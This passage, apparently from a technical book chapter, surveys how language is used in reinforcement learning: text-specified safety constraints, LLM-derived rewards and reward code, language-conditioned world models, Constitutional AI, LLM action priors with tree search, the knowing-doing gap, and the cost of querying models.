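The agent, POLCO, has two parts, one of which is an interpreter network. On the grid, the interpreter takes the sentence and the agent's current view and outputs a map with 1 in each forbidden cell and 0 elsewhere, and a number for the budget. For rules about the order of events, the interpreter also keeps a memory of where the agent has been. For the robot, it outputs the kind of object to avoid instead of a map.

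A policy network then chooses the action from the view, the map, the budget and a second map that tracks how much of the budget the agent has used. Suppose a sentence allows two steps into water and the agent has taken one. Every water cell in view holds $1-2=-1$ on the second map. After three steps into water, each holds $3-2=1$, and a positive value means the agent is over budget.

The interpreter is trained first, on data from an agent that moves at random. It learns to predict the correct map and budget for each sentence, which the true cost function provides. Its weights then stay fixed while the policy is trained by a constrained method related to CPO, using costs from the interpreter instead of the true function. In the test, the policy adapts to the new rewards under sentences not used in training, without any cost signal.

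POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as the alternatives and cut violations by a factor of up to 1.8, but Yang and colleagues describe the benchmark as far from solved. The main alternative, a single network that received the sentence and the view together, mostly failed to transfer what it had learned about the rules to the new rewards. Using a separate map also means that if two rules apply at once, the program can add their maps together without retraining the policy.

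The user of such an agent doesn't need mathematics, but its developer still does, to write the true cost function that trains the interpreter. The test sentences use new wording but cover the same kinds of rule and the same hazards as the training sentences, so the interpreter has no basis for understanding a sentence about a hazard absent from training, such as broken glass.

### Doing without the true cost

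A pretrained language model already relates words that the interpreter would have to learn from labelled examples. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, used two such models to remove the true cost function from training. GPT-3.5 first condenses the rule to its essentials. A smaller model, the encoder, turns the condensed rule into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that represents its meaning. Meanwhile a program with fixed templates describes the agent's situation in words, and the encoder turns that description into an embedding too. If $h_c$ is the embedding of the rule and $h_o$ that of the situation, their similarity is

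$$\cos(h_c,h_o)=\frac{h_c\cdot h_o}{\|h_c\|\,\|h_o\|}.$$

The method assigns a cost of 1 when the similarity between the embeddings of a rule and a situation exceeds a threshold, which is 0.4 on the grid and 0.55 for the robot. For example, if embeddings had two numbers, a rule at $(1,0)$ and a situation at $(0.8,0.6)$ would have a similarity of 0.8. This is above both thresholds, so the agent would receive a cost of 1.

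Lou and colleagues also trained the encoder on pairs of rules, so that rules forbidding the same thing get similar embeddings. This took only ten rounds of 128 pairs and raised the share of violations the method caught from 86.6% to 98.0%. About one alarm in ten was false. On a grid filled with lava except for one winding path, agents broke the rule 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 times when the researchers left out the condensing step. Asking GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule gave worse results than comparing embeddings.

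On some tasks these agents were safer than agents trained on the true cost. Lou and colleagues suspect that they learned from false alarms to avoid actions that were risky but allowed. The experiments used only 20 rules per task, and an engineer still had to write the templates and set the threshold.

Similarity has a basic weakness as a test for violations. "The agent is beside the lava" and "the agent is in the lava" both resemble a rule against lava, but only one describes a violation. SMALL, a method by Wang and colleagues for several agents that act together, adds a small language model that answers yes or no to the question of whether an agent is breaking the rule. The cost for agent $i$ at step $t$ is

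$$\hat c^{\,i}_t=v^i_t\,\max(0,d^i_t),$$

where $v^i_t$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $d^i_t$ is a score that rises with similarity. A situation that merely mentions lava now costs nothing.

Wang and colleagues tested the components of SMALL on two simulated four-legged robots that had to reach their targets and avoid obstacles, and averaged the results over three runs.

| Version | Reward | Violation cost |
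|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| Random numbers in place of the rule's embedding | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| No yes-or-no answer | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| No extra training for the encoder | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Raw text instead of a concise description | 7.9 | 9.6 |

Without the yes-or-no answer, the robots became so cautious that they lost more than half their reward. When random numbers replaced the rule, violations rose above those of ordinary agents, so the meaning of the text matters. The ordinary agents received the same text but no training signal to obey it. The drop from 22.4 to 5.8 therefore shows that a cost derived from text is much better than none, but it doesn't show how close that cost comes to a well-made cost function.

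Wang and colleagues also tested SMALL on four rules from Britain's Highway Code, using a simulated road with five learning cars and five others. Violations fell for every rule, but reward also fell by 10 to 15% in some cases. They call their description program brittle because a new kind of sensor would require a new program. SMALL provides no guarantees, so they suggest adding a shield or barrier function.

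### Extra reward from a language model's judgement

Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, used GPT-3 to turn the island robot's distance from the water into extra reward. Their prompt described a series of judgements about a navigation robot and said that the robot was not waterproof. It gave three examples: entering a blank square was neutral, entering one with a pit was bad, and entering one with money was good. It then asked about a square at some distance from water. The new reward is

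$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+P(\text{good}\mid s,a)-P(\text{bad}\mid s,a),$$

where $P$ is the probability that GPT-3 gives to each word as its answer. Probabilities of 0.1 for "good" and 0.4 for "bad", for example, would lower the reward by 0.3.

GPT-3 didn't see the grid. A short program turned the distance into one of four phrases, and each phrase received one value.

| Distance from water | Phrase in the prompt | Added reward |
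|---|---|---|
| 0 | in | −1 |
| 1 | close to | −0.3 |
| 2 | neither close to nor far from | 0.6 |
| 3 | far from | 0.95 |

Choi and colleagues trained a standard value-learning algorithm for 100,000 steps, ten times with the added reward and ten times without it. The added reward reduced the average number of steps into the water from 8,278 to 2,917, and both versions found the best route.

The robot still entered the water thousands of times, perhaps partly because of the size of the bonus. It still loses the usual 1 point per move, so it now loses 2 points for a step into the water, which ends the episode, and 5 points for a hundred steps on the driest squares. Until the robot has found the goal, entering the water early therefore still looks slightly better than wandering, although by far less than before. With a bonus above 1 for the dry squares, the robot could have earned points by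 never finishing. Choi and colleagues mention potential-based shaping as a safeguard against such changes to the best policy, but they added the values directly.

A person also supplied much of the knowledge in this experiment. The prompt included the key fact that the robot was not waterproof, and the environment measured the distance. GPT-3 connected the two. A robot with only a camera would need another program to describe each image in words, and any danger missing from the description could not affect the reward.

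### Reward code

A language model can also write the reward function as a program, which then runs at every step without further calls to the model. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated task and a sentence describing the goal. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions, and the system trained a policy with each. The system returned the best candidate to GPT-4 with training statistics, such as how each part of the reward had changed, and asked for improved versions. After five rounds, it kept the best function overall.

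These reward functions beat ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, and they helped a simulated hand learn to spin a pen. But one search takes 80 training runs, so it needs a fast simulator. It also needs a separate measure of success to pick the best candidate, so someone still has to define the goal. Eureka finds a reward that is easier to learn from than that measure alone.

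*DrEureka* (2024), by some of the same researchers, applied the approach to real robots. The language model also set how widely the simulator varied physical properties such as friction, so that the policy would still work outside the simulator. A four-legged robot trained this way walked 34% faster than one trained with a human-designed set-up, and another policy kept the robot balanced on a rolling yoga ball. The prompt included safety requirements because rewarding only speed can produce movements that would damage a real robot.

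### Telling an agent how its world works

A constraint or a reward specifies what the agent should avoid or seek, but a manual mostly describes how things behave. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues designed RLang, a programming language that can express such facts formally. An "effect" can specify that moving left lowers the agent's horizontal position by 1, that walls block movement, or that lava reduces the reward by one point. An "action restriction" can forbid moving up whenever the cell above is on a list of lava cells.

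These statements need not be exactly right. In the lava test, the RLang program described every move as successful, although each move failed a third of the time. The agent could correct its first estimates from experience.

An RLang statement has one exact meaning, but the person writing it has to know how the program represents positions and where the lava is. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues left translating ordinary sentences into RLang for later work. Other researchers have trained world models that take ordinary sentences directly as input.

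*Learning to Model the World With Language* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2024) presents Dynalang, an agent that extends DreamerV3. At each time step, Dynalang receives one image and one piece of text, usually a word or part of one, and its world model learns to predict what comes next. If the agent reads "the book is in the bedroom" and later finds the book there, the sentence would have improved its prediction. Training therefore strengthens the link between the words and the place, even if the book earns no reward. The policy then learns from experience simulated by the model, as in other Dreamer agents.

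Lin and colleagues tested this in a simulated home with 38 tasks, such as finding objects and opening rubbish bins. The agent received hints about where things were and how each bin opened, and a correction when it walked the wrong way. Dynalang scored higher with the hints than with the task description alone. R2D2, an agent without a world model, got worse as the variety of hints grew. A sentence such as "I put the bowls away" doesn't correspond to any one action, so learning how to respond to it from reward alone is harder than learning what it predicts about the inside of the cupboard.

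A model that predicts text can also learn from text alone. Dynalang performed better in a game with written instructions after its model was trained on two million short stories (about 500 million tokens).

### Manuals for new games

The game Messenger has become the usual test of whether an agent has understood a manual or only memorised its training games. The agent is a courier on a 10-by-10 grid who must fetch a message from one character, deliver it to another and avoid an enemy. The manual describes each character's role, for example that the ferry chasing the agent is an enemy, and the roles change from game to game. The agent gets 0.5 points for fetching the message and 1 more for delivering it, and loses 1 point if it fails.

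Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Guided World Models*, trained a world model on 100,000 recorded games and their manuals. The model had to learn from the recordings which symbol on the grid stood for which character, such as a ferry. For each symbol, the network searches the manual for the sentence that names the character, then attaches that sentence's words for role and movement to the symbol. In the hardest test, the characters appeared in new combinations and each had a new role or way of moving.

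In the hardest test, 70% of this model's predictions of a reward or penalty were correct, compared with 15% for a model without the manual and 50% for a standard text-reading network. Giving the model correctly parsed sentences raised its figure only to 77%.

Zhang and colleagues then used the model to let an agent plan games it had never played. The agent received corrections to its plans from a simulated expert and corrections to its model from the manual. In the hardest setting, its average reward was three to four times that of an agent whose model had no text. A written correction to a world model can also improve many policies at once. If a person tells a household robot that the floor is slippery, the model changes for every task the robot practises in it.

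Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, removed the need for an expert. Their agent, LED-WM, also matches sentences to characters, and it uses each character's movement as a clue. At every step it computes

$$D=\frac{p_i-p_a}{\|p_i-p_a\|}\cdot\frac{p_i-p_i'}{\|p_i-p_i'\|},$$

where $p_i$ is the character's position, $p_i'$ its position one step earlier, and $p_a$ the agent's position. The result is 1 for a character that moves directly away from the agent and −1 for one that heads straight for it, which helps the network decide which symbol the phrase "chasing you" refers to.

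In the hardest test by Zhang and colleagues, LED-WM averaged 1.16 points out of 1.5, compared with at most 0.62 for the earlier model with expert help. Dynalang, which has no mechanism for matching sentences to characters, learned its training games well but won almost none of the unseen games in the original version of Messenger.

LED-WM's success depended on which part of the game was new. It won 96.6% of unseen games with the same mix of movements as all its training games, in which one character chased, one fled and one stood still. In games with other mixes, such as three chasers, it won 51.6%. An agent without a world model won 76% of those games, probably because its training discouraged shortcuts such as assuming that a dog is always the goal. In games with five characters, LED-WM won 35%.

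LED-WM also needed practice, even though it could read the manual. It took 10 million steps and 24 hours on an H100 chip to learn the games with three characters, and twice as many steps and three times as long to learn those with five. Once the agent has learned what the manual's sentences mean, the manual reduces the training it needs for the next game.

### Language models as world models

A pretrained language model has already learned a great deal about how things behave, so it can serve as a world model without training on the task. The prompt describes the current state and a proposed action, and the model predicts what happens next. For example, it can predict that a robot that isn't waterproof will break down if it steps into a lake, without anyone having to damage a robot to find out. A planner can then compare the predicted results of several actions. A language model can also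 supply an action prior, by proposing actions instead of predicting their results.

This kind of general knowledge doesn't include the rules of a particular game, which an agent has to learn from a description or from experience. Lou and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Nottingham and colleagues in which a language model generates a world model as a hypothesis. The agent uses it to decide what to explore and checks it against what happens.

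A language model can misread a description. Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT identify the character in each sentence of the Messenger manuals, and it was right about 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all three characters right in only about 73% of games. In the hardest test, the world model that relied on ChatGPT predicted rewards correctly 25% of the time, far less often than the network that had learned to read the manuals from recorded games.

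Predictions are easier to check when they come from a computer program. In *WorldCoder*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had a language model write a program that computes the next state and reward. The system runs this program on the agent's recorded experience, and the language model revises the code where a prediction is wrong. The result resembles an RLang program, but written by a language model. It runs quickly and a person can inspect it, but it suits worlds with clear rules better than a conversation or a crowded street.

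### Written principles for language models

Developers also use text to shape the behaviour of language models themselves. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human judgements about harmful answers with a model's judgements based on written principles. They began with a model trained to be helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The model criticised its own answer using a principle picked at random from a list of 16, then rewrote the answer. After several rounds, the team trained the model to produce the rewritten answers directly, much as in behaviour cloning.

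A second stage turned the principles into a reward. The model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the better one according to a given principle. Its probabilities for the two choices became the targets for a reward model like those trained on human comparisons. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the team limited them to between 0.4 and 0.6. By the formula that DROPJ uses, a target of 0.6 corresponds to a reward difference of only $\ln 1.5\approx0.41$. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model on this reward. The judging model supplied about 183,000 comparisons for harmlessness, while people still supplied about 135,000 for helpfulness.

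Anthropic later replaced its list of separate principles with *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which explains why Claude models should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Anthropic expects explanations to carry over better than rules alone to situations nobody foresaw. Claude models use the document to produce training material, including conversations where it is relevant, answers that fit it, and rankings of possible answers.

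Yang and colleagues could check their interpreter's map against the true one, cell by cell. There is no comparable reference for checking how a model interprets a constitution, so when the model that ranks the answers misreads the text, its mistake can enter the next model's training unless a person notices it.

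## Language models as a guide to action

Besides writing rewards and predicting results, a language model can propose the agent's next action. If the agent has to find a lettuce, the model can suggest the fridge, because that is where lettuce is kept in most writing about kitchens. Without the suggestion, the agent might open cupboards at random. The agent can use such suggestions as an action prior, which it then corrects from experience.

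A language model produces text, so a program has to turn that text into a choice among the available actions. The program can compute how likely the model is to write the name of each action, or it can let the model write freely and use a simple rule to match the answer to an available action. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, tested both methods on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with up to 50 actions available at a time. The 7-billion-parameter model Qwen1.5, without further training, put the right object in the right place in 19% of tasks with matching, but it never succeeded with computed probabilities.

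Their formula may explain part of the difference. It gives each action a weight of $e^{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of its text, so every weight lies between 1 and about 2.7. Among 50 actions, the agent would pick one with $p=0.3$ only about 3% of the time, compared with 2% if it chose at random.

### Choosing among suggestions

The method of Yan and colleagues leaves the language model unchanged and learns which of its suggestions to trust. In each state $s$, the model writes $k$ suggestions, usually five, which form a candidate list $C(s)=\{a_1,\dots,a_k\}$. A value network estimates $Q$ for each candidate, and the agent picks candidate $i$ with probability

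$$q(a_i)=\frac{\exp(Q(s,a_i)/\alpha)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(Q(s,a_j)/\alpha)} .$$

This formula has no term for the prior because the prior already determines how often each action is sampled. Suppose the model suggests action A three times and actions B and C once each, and B has a value of 1 while A and C have 0. At $\alpha=1$, the agent picks B with probability $e/(e+4)\approx0.40$. The formula for a KL penalty gives the same answer for a prior of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and Yan and colleagues prove that the two rules agree in general as $k$ grows. On ALFWorld they set $\alpha$ to 0.01, so a candidate with a value 0.05 higher than another's is about 150 times as likely to be chosen.

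After the action, the agent receives a reward $r$ and reaches a new state $s'$. The language model suggests candidates there too, and the value of the action moves towards

$$y=r+\gamma\max_{a'\in C(s')}Q(s',a').$$

Ordinary value learning takes this maximum over every available action. A short list leaves fewer chances to pick an overrated one.

This procedure, DQN-Prior, learns from the agent's own play. An offline version, CQL-Prior, learns from recordings and adds a loss that holds down the values of candidates the recordings don't contain, much as DQfD did with demonstrations. Another version, GFlan-Prior, trains a small language model as the policy, with a KL penalty for departing from the larger model's suggestions. It estimates the penalty from five suggestions per state.

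On ALFWorld, algorithms without the language model's suggestions struggled to start learning, because the only reward comes at the end of a task. DQN-Prior did much better, and GFlan-Prior roughly matched it but was more sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$. Suggestions also helped when there were few actions to choose from. In the cooking game Overcooked, which offers at most eight actions, the language model alone could not make a salad, but an agent choosing among its suggestions could.

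The offline results show how much data the prior saved. The table gives the average reward, and each column heading gives the number of recorded steps. In Overcooked, the agent earns 0.2 for chopping the tomato, 0.2 for chopping the lettuce, and 1 for delivering the salad.

| Method | ALFWorld, 6,572 | Salad, 1,186 | Salad, 3,892 | Salad, 23,869 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
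| CQL | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.33 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.91 | not reported |
| DQN-Prior | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.81 | not reported |
| CQL-Prior | 0.80 | 1.01 | 1.19 | not reported |

CQL, the algorithm without suggestions, hadn't learned to deliver a salad from 11,939 recorded steps, while CQL-Prior learned to do so from 1,186. The reported reduction in data of over 90% is based on this one task and measures how soon the agent starts to succeed, not its final performance. A finished salad earns a total reward of almost 1.4, so CQL-Prior, with an average of 1.01, still failed quite often. With 23,869 steps, plain CQL outscored every CQL-Prior result in the table.

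On ALFWorld, behaviour cloning averaged only 0.31, even though the recordings contained only good examples, which should favour it. The language model alone scored 0.19, and CQL-Prior, which combined the language model's suggestions with values learned from the same recordings, scored 0.80. On the salad task, about half the recorded steps were bad examples, which a clone copies along with the good ones. Still, cloning from 3,892 steps came fairly close to CQL-Prior with 1,186, so cloning may be good enough where recordings are easy to collect.

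### When the right action is not on the list

If the language model gives the right action a probability of 0.05, five suggestions include it with probability $1-0.95^5\approx0.23$. If the task needs three such actions in a row, five suggestions at each step include the right action all three times only about 1% of the time.

A missing action also distorts what the agent learns. Suppose only that action leads to the goal, which is worth 1, and every other action in the state is worth 0. In 23% of samples, the best candidate is worth 1, and in the rest it is worth 0, so the agent learns that reaching the state is worth about 0.23. It will then prefer another route with a guaranteed reward of 0.3.

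Raising the chance to 90% would take 45 suggestions, almost as many as ALFWorld has actions, so most of the saving would disappear. Longer lists can also lower the success rate. Yan and colleagues trained their offline value network with five suggestions from a 7-billion-parameter model, then tested it with suggestions from a 14-billion-parameter one. Success was 73% with five suggestions, 92% with ten and 73% with fifteen. They suspect that long lists contain actions whose values the network never learned. A longer list also doesn't help if the language model gives the right action zero probability, because it will never suggest that action.

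A list can also include actions that sound right but don't work. A robot told to put an open box in a cupboard can grip it from the top or the side and place it upright or flat, but some of these options may spill the contents or be out of reach. In *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Luijkx, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list such options before training. The robot then chose among them by their learned values, with a bonus for options it had rarely tried. A simple controller moved the arm towards the chosen position, and reinforcement learning added corrections to each movement. In most tests on three simulated tasks, the robot needed fewer trials than one that started from 25 good demonstrations.

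### Tree search with suggestions at the root

Looking ahead is another way to check a suggestion. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, combined a language model with an agent called UniZero, which plans by tree search in a learned world model, as MuZero does. At the root of the tree, which represents the real current situation, PriorZero mixes two action priors:

$$P(a)=\tfrac12\,\pi_{\text{WM}}(a)+\tfrac12\,\pi_{\text{LLM}}(a),$$

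where $\pi_{\text{WM}}$ comes from the world model and $\pi_{\text{LLM}}$ from the language model. Deeper in the tree, the search uses the world model's prior alone.

In one example from the text adventure Detective, the agent had been walking back and forth between a hallway and an empty closet to the north. The world model still gave going north a probability of 0.59 and going west, towards the rest of the house, 0.24. The language model, which had the game's history in its prompt, gave north 0.02 and west 0.95. The mixture gave north 0.305 and west 0.595, so the search tried west first. The search can still switch to another direction if the world model predicts that west leads nowhere.

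PriorZero uses the language model's suggestions only at the root because only the root has a text description. The deeper states are lists of numbers produced by the world model, and a program would have to generate a description of each one before a language model could process it. Using only the root also means the system calls the language model once per move instead of at every simulated step.

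The language model is also trained, with 200 updates after every 2,000 updates of the world model. Its updates raise the probability of actions that turned out better than the world model's estimate for that state. In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, a fixed language model helped early on, but performance plateaued at a lower level. Training the language model from the start, while the world model's estimates were still meaningless, caused performance on the long game Zork I to collapse.

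They compared PriorZero with four other ways of using a language model, all on Detective:

| Use of the language model | Result | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It picks every action, without training | Stuck at a low score | It does not learn from the game or look ahead |
| Reinforcement learning trains it as the whole policy | Stuck at a low score | Rare rewards give little information about which action deserved credit |
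| It replaces the network that predicts the next state | Stuck at a low score | Training on text prepares it to predict words, not the effects of actions |
| It turns descriptions into numbers for another agent | Steady progress, but below PriorZero | Its fixed representation omits distinctions that matter in the game |

The comparison used one short game, and Xiong and colleagues ran the failed variants only once. The language models also differed in size, from 0.5 billion parameters for predicting states to 4 billion for encoding text. The failures may therefore reflect these particular set-ups as much as the general approaches.

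The main results compare PriorZero with UniZero, which has the same world model and search but no language model, over three runs.

| Game | Most actions available | Longest game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acorn Court | 45 | 50 steps | PriorZero reached high scores much earlier |
| OmniQuest | 25 | 100 steps | PriorZero reached high scores much earlier |
| Detective | 12 | 100 steps | UniZero learned faster at first, then PriorZero overtook it |
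| Zork I | 55 | 500 steps | PriorZero ended with a higher score |

UniZero's early lead in Detective is consistent with the game's small number of actions. The search simulates 25 continuations per move, enough to try each of 12 actions about twice, so a language model's suggestions help little. They may help more with 55 actions, because the search cannot try them all.

Xiong and colleagues also trained both agents on 18 levels of BabyAI, a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions. PriorZero averaged 0.82 and UniZero 0.79. On one level, whose instructions specify objects by location, PriorZero scored 0.96 and UniZero scored 0. That level alone would add about 0.05 to PriorZero's average, more than the 0.03 difference between the agents. The scores for individual levels and the averages come from different numbers of runs, but they suggest that the language model helped a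 lot with one kind of instruction and little with the rest.

### Advice the agent may ignore

DQN-Prior can only choose from the language model's list. A looser approach gives the agent the model's suggestion as an extra input, and the agent learns whether to follow it. Jain and Grossmann (2025), in *Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations*, did this in BabyAI. Every five steps, Llama 3 70B received a map drawn in text characters and suggested a move. The agent received the suggestion and a signal showing whether one was available, and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. For comparison, some agents received perfect suggestions from a planning program.

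| Task | No suggestions | Language model | Perfect suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a particular door | 74.2% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

On the easiest task, the agent with suggestions reached 50% success after 120,000 steps instead of 1.08 million, nine times as fast. Both agents eventually succeeded every time, so the suggestions sped up learning without improving final success. On the door task, learning was only 1.2 times as fast. The hardest task had the largest gain in final success, but that gain fell to less than two percentage points when suggestions came every ten steps, and to about three when the agent also received the written instruction.

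In a sample of 30 suggestions, about 73% were the best possible move. This agent can learn to discount the other 27%, whereas an agent that had to follow every suggestion would keep repeating them. But it also has to learn to use the good suggestions, and even with perfect ones it succeeded on the hardest task only 42.1% of the time.

*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested compulsory advice in Craftax-Classic, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 achievements. A language model wrote a program that sets the agent's current goals, and an action mask blocked every action the model classed as irrelevant to those goals. The mask always applied in the strict version. In the relaxed version, it was fully binding only around the middle of training, because each blocked action became available again with a probability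 that started at 1, fell to 0 by 40% of the way through training, and returned to 1 by 80%.

After 10 million steps, the relaxed version scored 43.9%, the version without a mask 40.0% and the strict version 38.5%. The strict mask helped early in training but later kept the agent from better strategies. The final gap between the strict version and the one without a mask is smaller than the variation between runs, so the clearer finding is that relaxing the mask works better than enforcing it.

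### Knowing and doing

A language model may describe a situation correctly and then choose an action that doesn't fit the description, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *PaperGuide* (2026) measured this gap with a test from a 2025 study by Schmied and colleagues. In this test, the model chooses among three options with unknown average rewards. It has to score each one with a formula like the one in CSRL, which adds a bonus for options with few trials, and then pick the option with the highest score.

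Over 3,200 decisions, the language model Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in 13.7%, and it picked the right option in only 41.6% of those. Picking at random would be right a third of the time. A version trained to search and read scientific papers reasoned correctly in 16.5% of decisions and picked the right option in 50.3% of those. Both models often chose wrongly after reasoning correctly, but wrong reasoning was the more common problem in this test.

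Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, looked inside a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, as it fetched a key and opened a door in a small grid world. They trained simple classifiers to read the agent's position and other facts from the network's internal activity, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each state. If $b(s)$ is the probability that the decoded belief gives to state $s$, and $g(s,a)$ the inferred value of where action $a$ leads from there, the gap for the action actually taken, $a_t$, is

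$$R=\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,g(s,a)-\sum_s b(s)\,g(s,a_t).$$

Suppose the belief assigns probability 0.9 to the key being on the left and 0.1 to it being on the right, and moving towards the key is worth 1. Going left then has an expected value of 0.9 and going right 0.1, so an agent that goes right has a gap of 0.8. If the agent goes left and the key is on the right, the gap is zero, because the action matched the belief even though the belief was wrong.

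Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned in writing. The classifiers found the exact position less often after reasoning than before, so the improvement seems to come from better use of the information rather than a more accurate belief. Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly answered, when asked separately, that a wall blocked its chosen direction, but still moved into the wall.

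The size of the gap is less certain than its direction because the size depends on the inferred values. Those values predicted only 45% of the model's actions in new states after reasoning, and 29% before.

Language models also explore too little. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that they tend to settle on whichever option has given the highest reward so far, and that further training raises their average reward without fully fixing this. Models trained with reinforcement learning to imitate a good exploration rule often outscored the rule, but some did so by abandoning an option after a few poor results. If the best option gives a reward 70% of the time, two tries in a row will both fail with probability 9%, and an agent that then abandons it for good will never discover the mistake. This is a reason to let another algorithm decide when to try an option that seems unlikely to be the best.

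### Pretrained models as starting policies

A language model can also be the policy itself. Training on text gives it prior knowledge, as demonstrations did for the Minecraft agent in Video PreTraining, and reinforcement learning then adjusts its weights. Shunyu Yao, who built an early game-playing agent on a pretrained language model, argues in *The Second Half* that this prior knowledge mattered more than the algorithms researchers spent decades improving.

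Yao divides reinforcement learning into algorithms, environments and priors. Researchers concentrated on algorithms and usually started their agents without prior knowledge. OpenAI then tried to turn the whole digital world into training environments, but its agents never came close to using a computer well, and skills from one domain did not carry over to another. Yao argues that the agents lacked the general knowledge that models acquire from text, and that with this knowledge and a suitable environment, the algorithm "might be the most trivial part" of reinforcement learning.

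Text alone was not enough either. Yao's early agent, CALM, needed millions of steps to improve at a single game and could not transfer what it learned to new games. Yao thinks it needed to reason before acting, for example to work out that a dungeon is dangerous and that a locked chest may hold a weapon. Treating thoughts as extra actions ought to make learning harder, since there are endless useless thoughts to try. Yao compares this to choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a million dollars, after an endless row of empty boxes has been added. A model pretrained on text can cope because it already favours useful lines of thought.

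Yao's argument is based on history rather than an experiment, but the ALFWorld results of Yan and colleagues allow a small test of it. Adding suggestions raised DQN's score from 0.27 to 0.49 and CQL's from 0.03 to 0.80. Switching from DQN to CQL therefore raised the score with suggestions but lowered it without them. The prior made the larger difference, as Yao would expect, but the algorithm also mattered a lot. PriorZero also performed much better with its language model than direct reinforcement learning did, by adding a world model and search.

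Like the cloned Minecraft policy, a pretrained model has to succeed occasionally before training can improve it. If a model solves a task in 2% of attempts, the probability of at least one success in 64 attempts is 73%. If it solves the task once in a thousand attempts, the probability is 6%. Jiang, Marangola and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Driven Exploration*, found a way to start from no successes. A pretrained robot model told to "close the microwave" picked up a mug instead, probably because a similar task in its training had involved one. Random variation in its movements mostly produced the same mistake. A second model used video of the failures to rewrite the instruction as "push on the microwave door until it shuts". The robot then succeeded without any change to its model's weights.

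Reinforcement learning then made the behaviour reliable. Each update reinforced successful movements under both the new wording and the original, and the robot practised with the original wording a larger share of the time as its success rate rose. On three real tasks, the method tripled the robot's average success rate in under an hour.

### New abilities or better selection

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or makes it choose more reliably among those it already has. A higher score is consistent with both. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises its success rate on a single attempt to 80%, the model is far more useful, but it could already solve the problem before training. Evidence of a new ability would be a problem that the trained model solves and the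 original doesn't, even after as many attempts as it is practical to run.

The microwave task is a clear case of selection, because changing the instruction was enough to produce the missing behaviour. Ordinary training with random movements also worked eventually, though later and less well, so the original instruction must have led to success on rare occasions. Yan and colleagues report another case, in which a 4-billion-parameter model completed none of the ALFWorld tasks alone but 62% when a value network chose among fifteen suggestions at each step. The model's weights stayed the same throughout.

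PriorZero provides some evidence that training does more than select among the language model's existing suggestions. A fixed language model levelled off below one that kept learning, whereas the two should have done equally well if selection were enough. However, on several BabyAI levels the trained language model scored close to zero by itself while the complete system reached at least 0.90, so most of the new ability on those levels was in the world model and the search.

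Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It completes the task about once in ten million attempts. If training raises each step to 95%, the model succeeds 60% of the time, although it could already do every step. AlphaGo Zero is the extreme case. Its random early play could already produce any legal move, and training only changed how often it chose each one. But AlphaGo Zero trained on millions of games, while each PriorZero run on a text adventure lasted about 50,000 steps, so experiments of that length are weak evidence of what much longer training could add.

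## What language-based priors cost and how reliable they are

A developer pays for a language model's pretraining once and spreads the cost across its users. If pretraining cost $1 billion and customers used a quadrillion tokens, the developer would have to recover $1 per million tokens. Someone with a new task therefore pays mainly for queries, and gets the model's knowledge of kitchens and dungeons for a tiny fraction of what it cost to produce.

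### The price of asking

Suppose an agent queries a language model for a suggestion at each of a million steps, and each query takes 500 tokens, including the answer. The total is 500 million tokens, which would cost $500 at $1 per million, or $7,500 at the $15 per million that Mechanize assumed for text a model writes. Providers usually charge less for prompt tokens than for answer tokens, so $7,500 is a high estimate if most of the tokens are in the prompt.

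Querying a language model costs more when it reasons before answering. In PriorZero, Xiong and colleagues have the model first describe the situation without recommending anything, because a model that has already picked an action tends to generate after-the-fact justifications for it. Adding 1,000 tokens to each query for this description would triple the cost.

To reduce the number of queries, the program can query the language model only at every fifth step, or store the model's answers and reuse them when a situation recurs. It can also use the answers to train a small network that replaces the model, a method called distillation. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that 90% of situations repeat earlier ones and that 50,000 answers are enough to train the small network.

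| Method | Queries | Cost at $1 per million tokens | Cost at $15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask at every step | 1,000,000 | $500 | $7,500 |
| Ask at every fifth step | 200,000 | $100 | $1,500 |
| Store and reuse answers | 100,000 | $50 | $750 |
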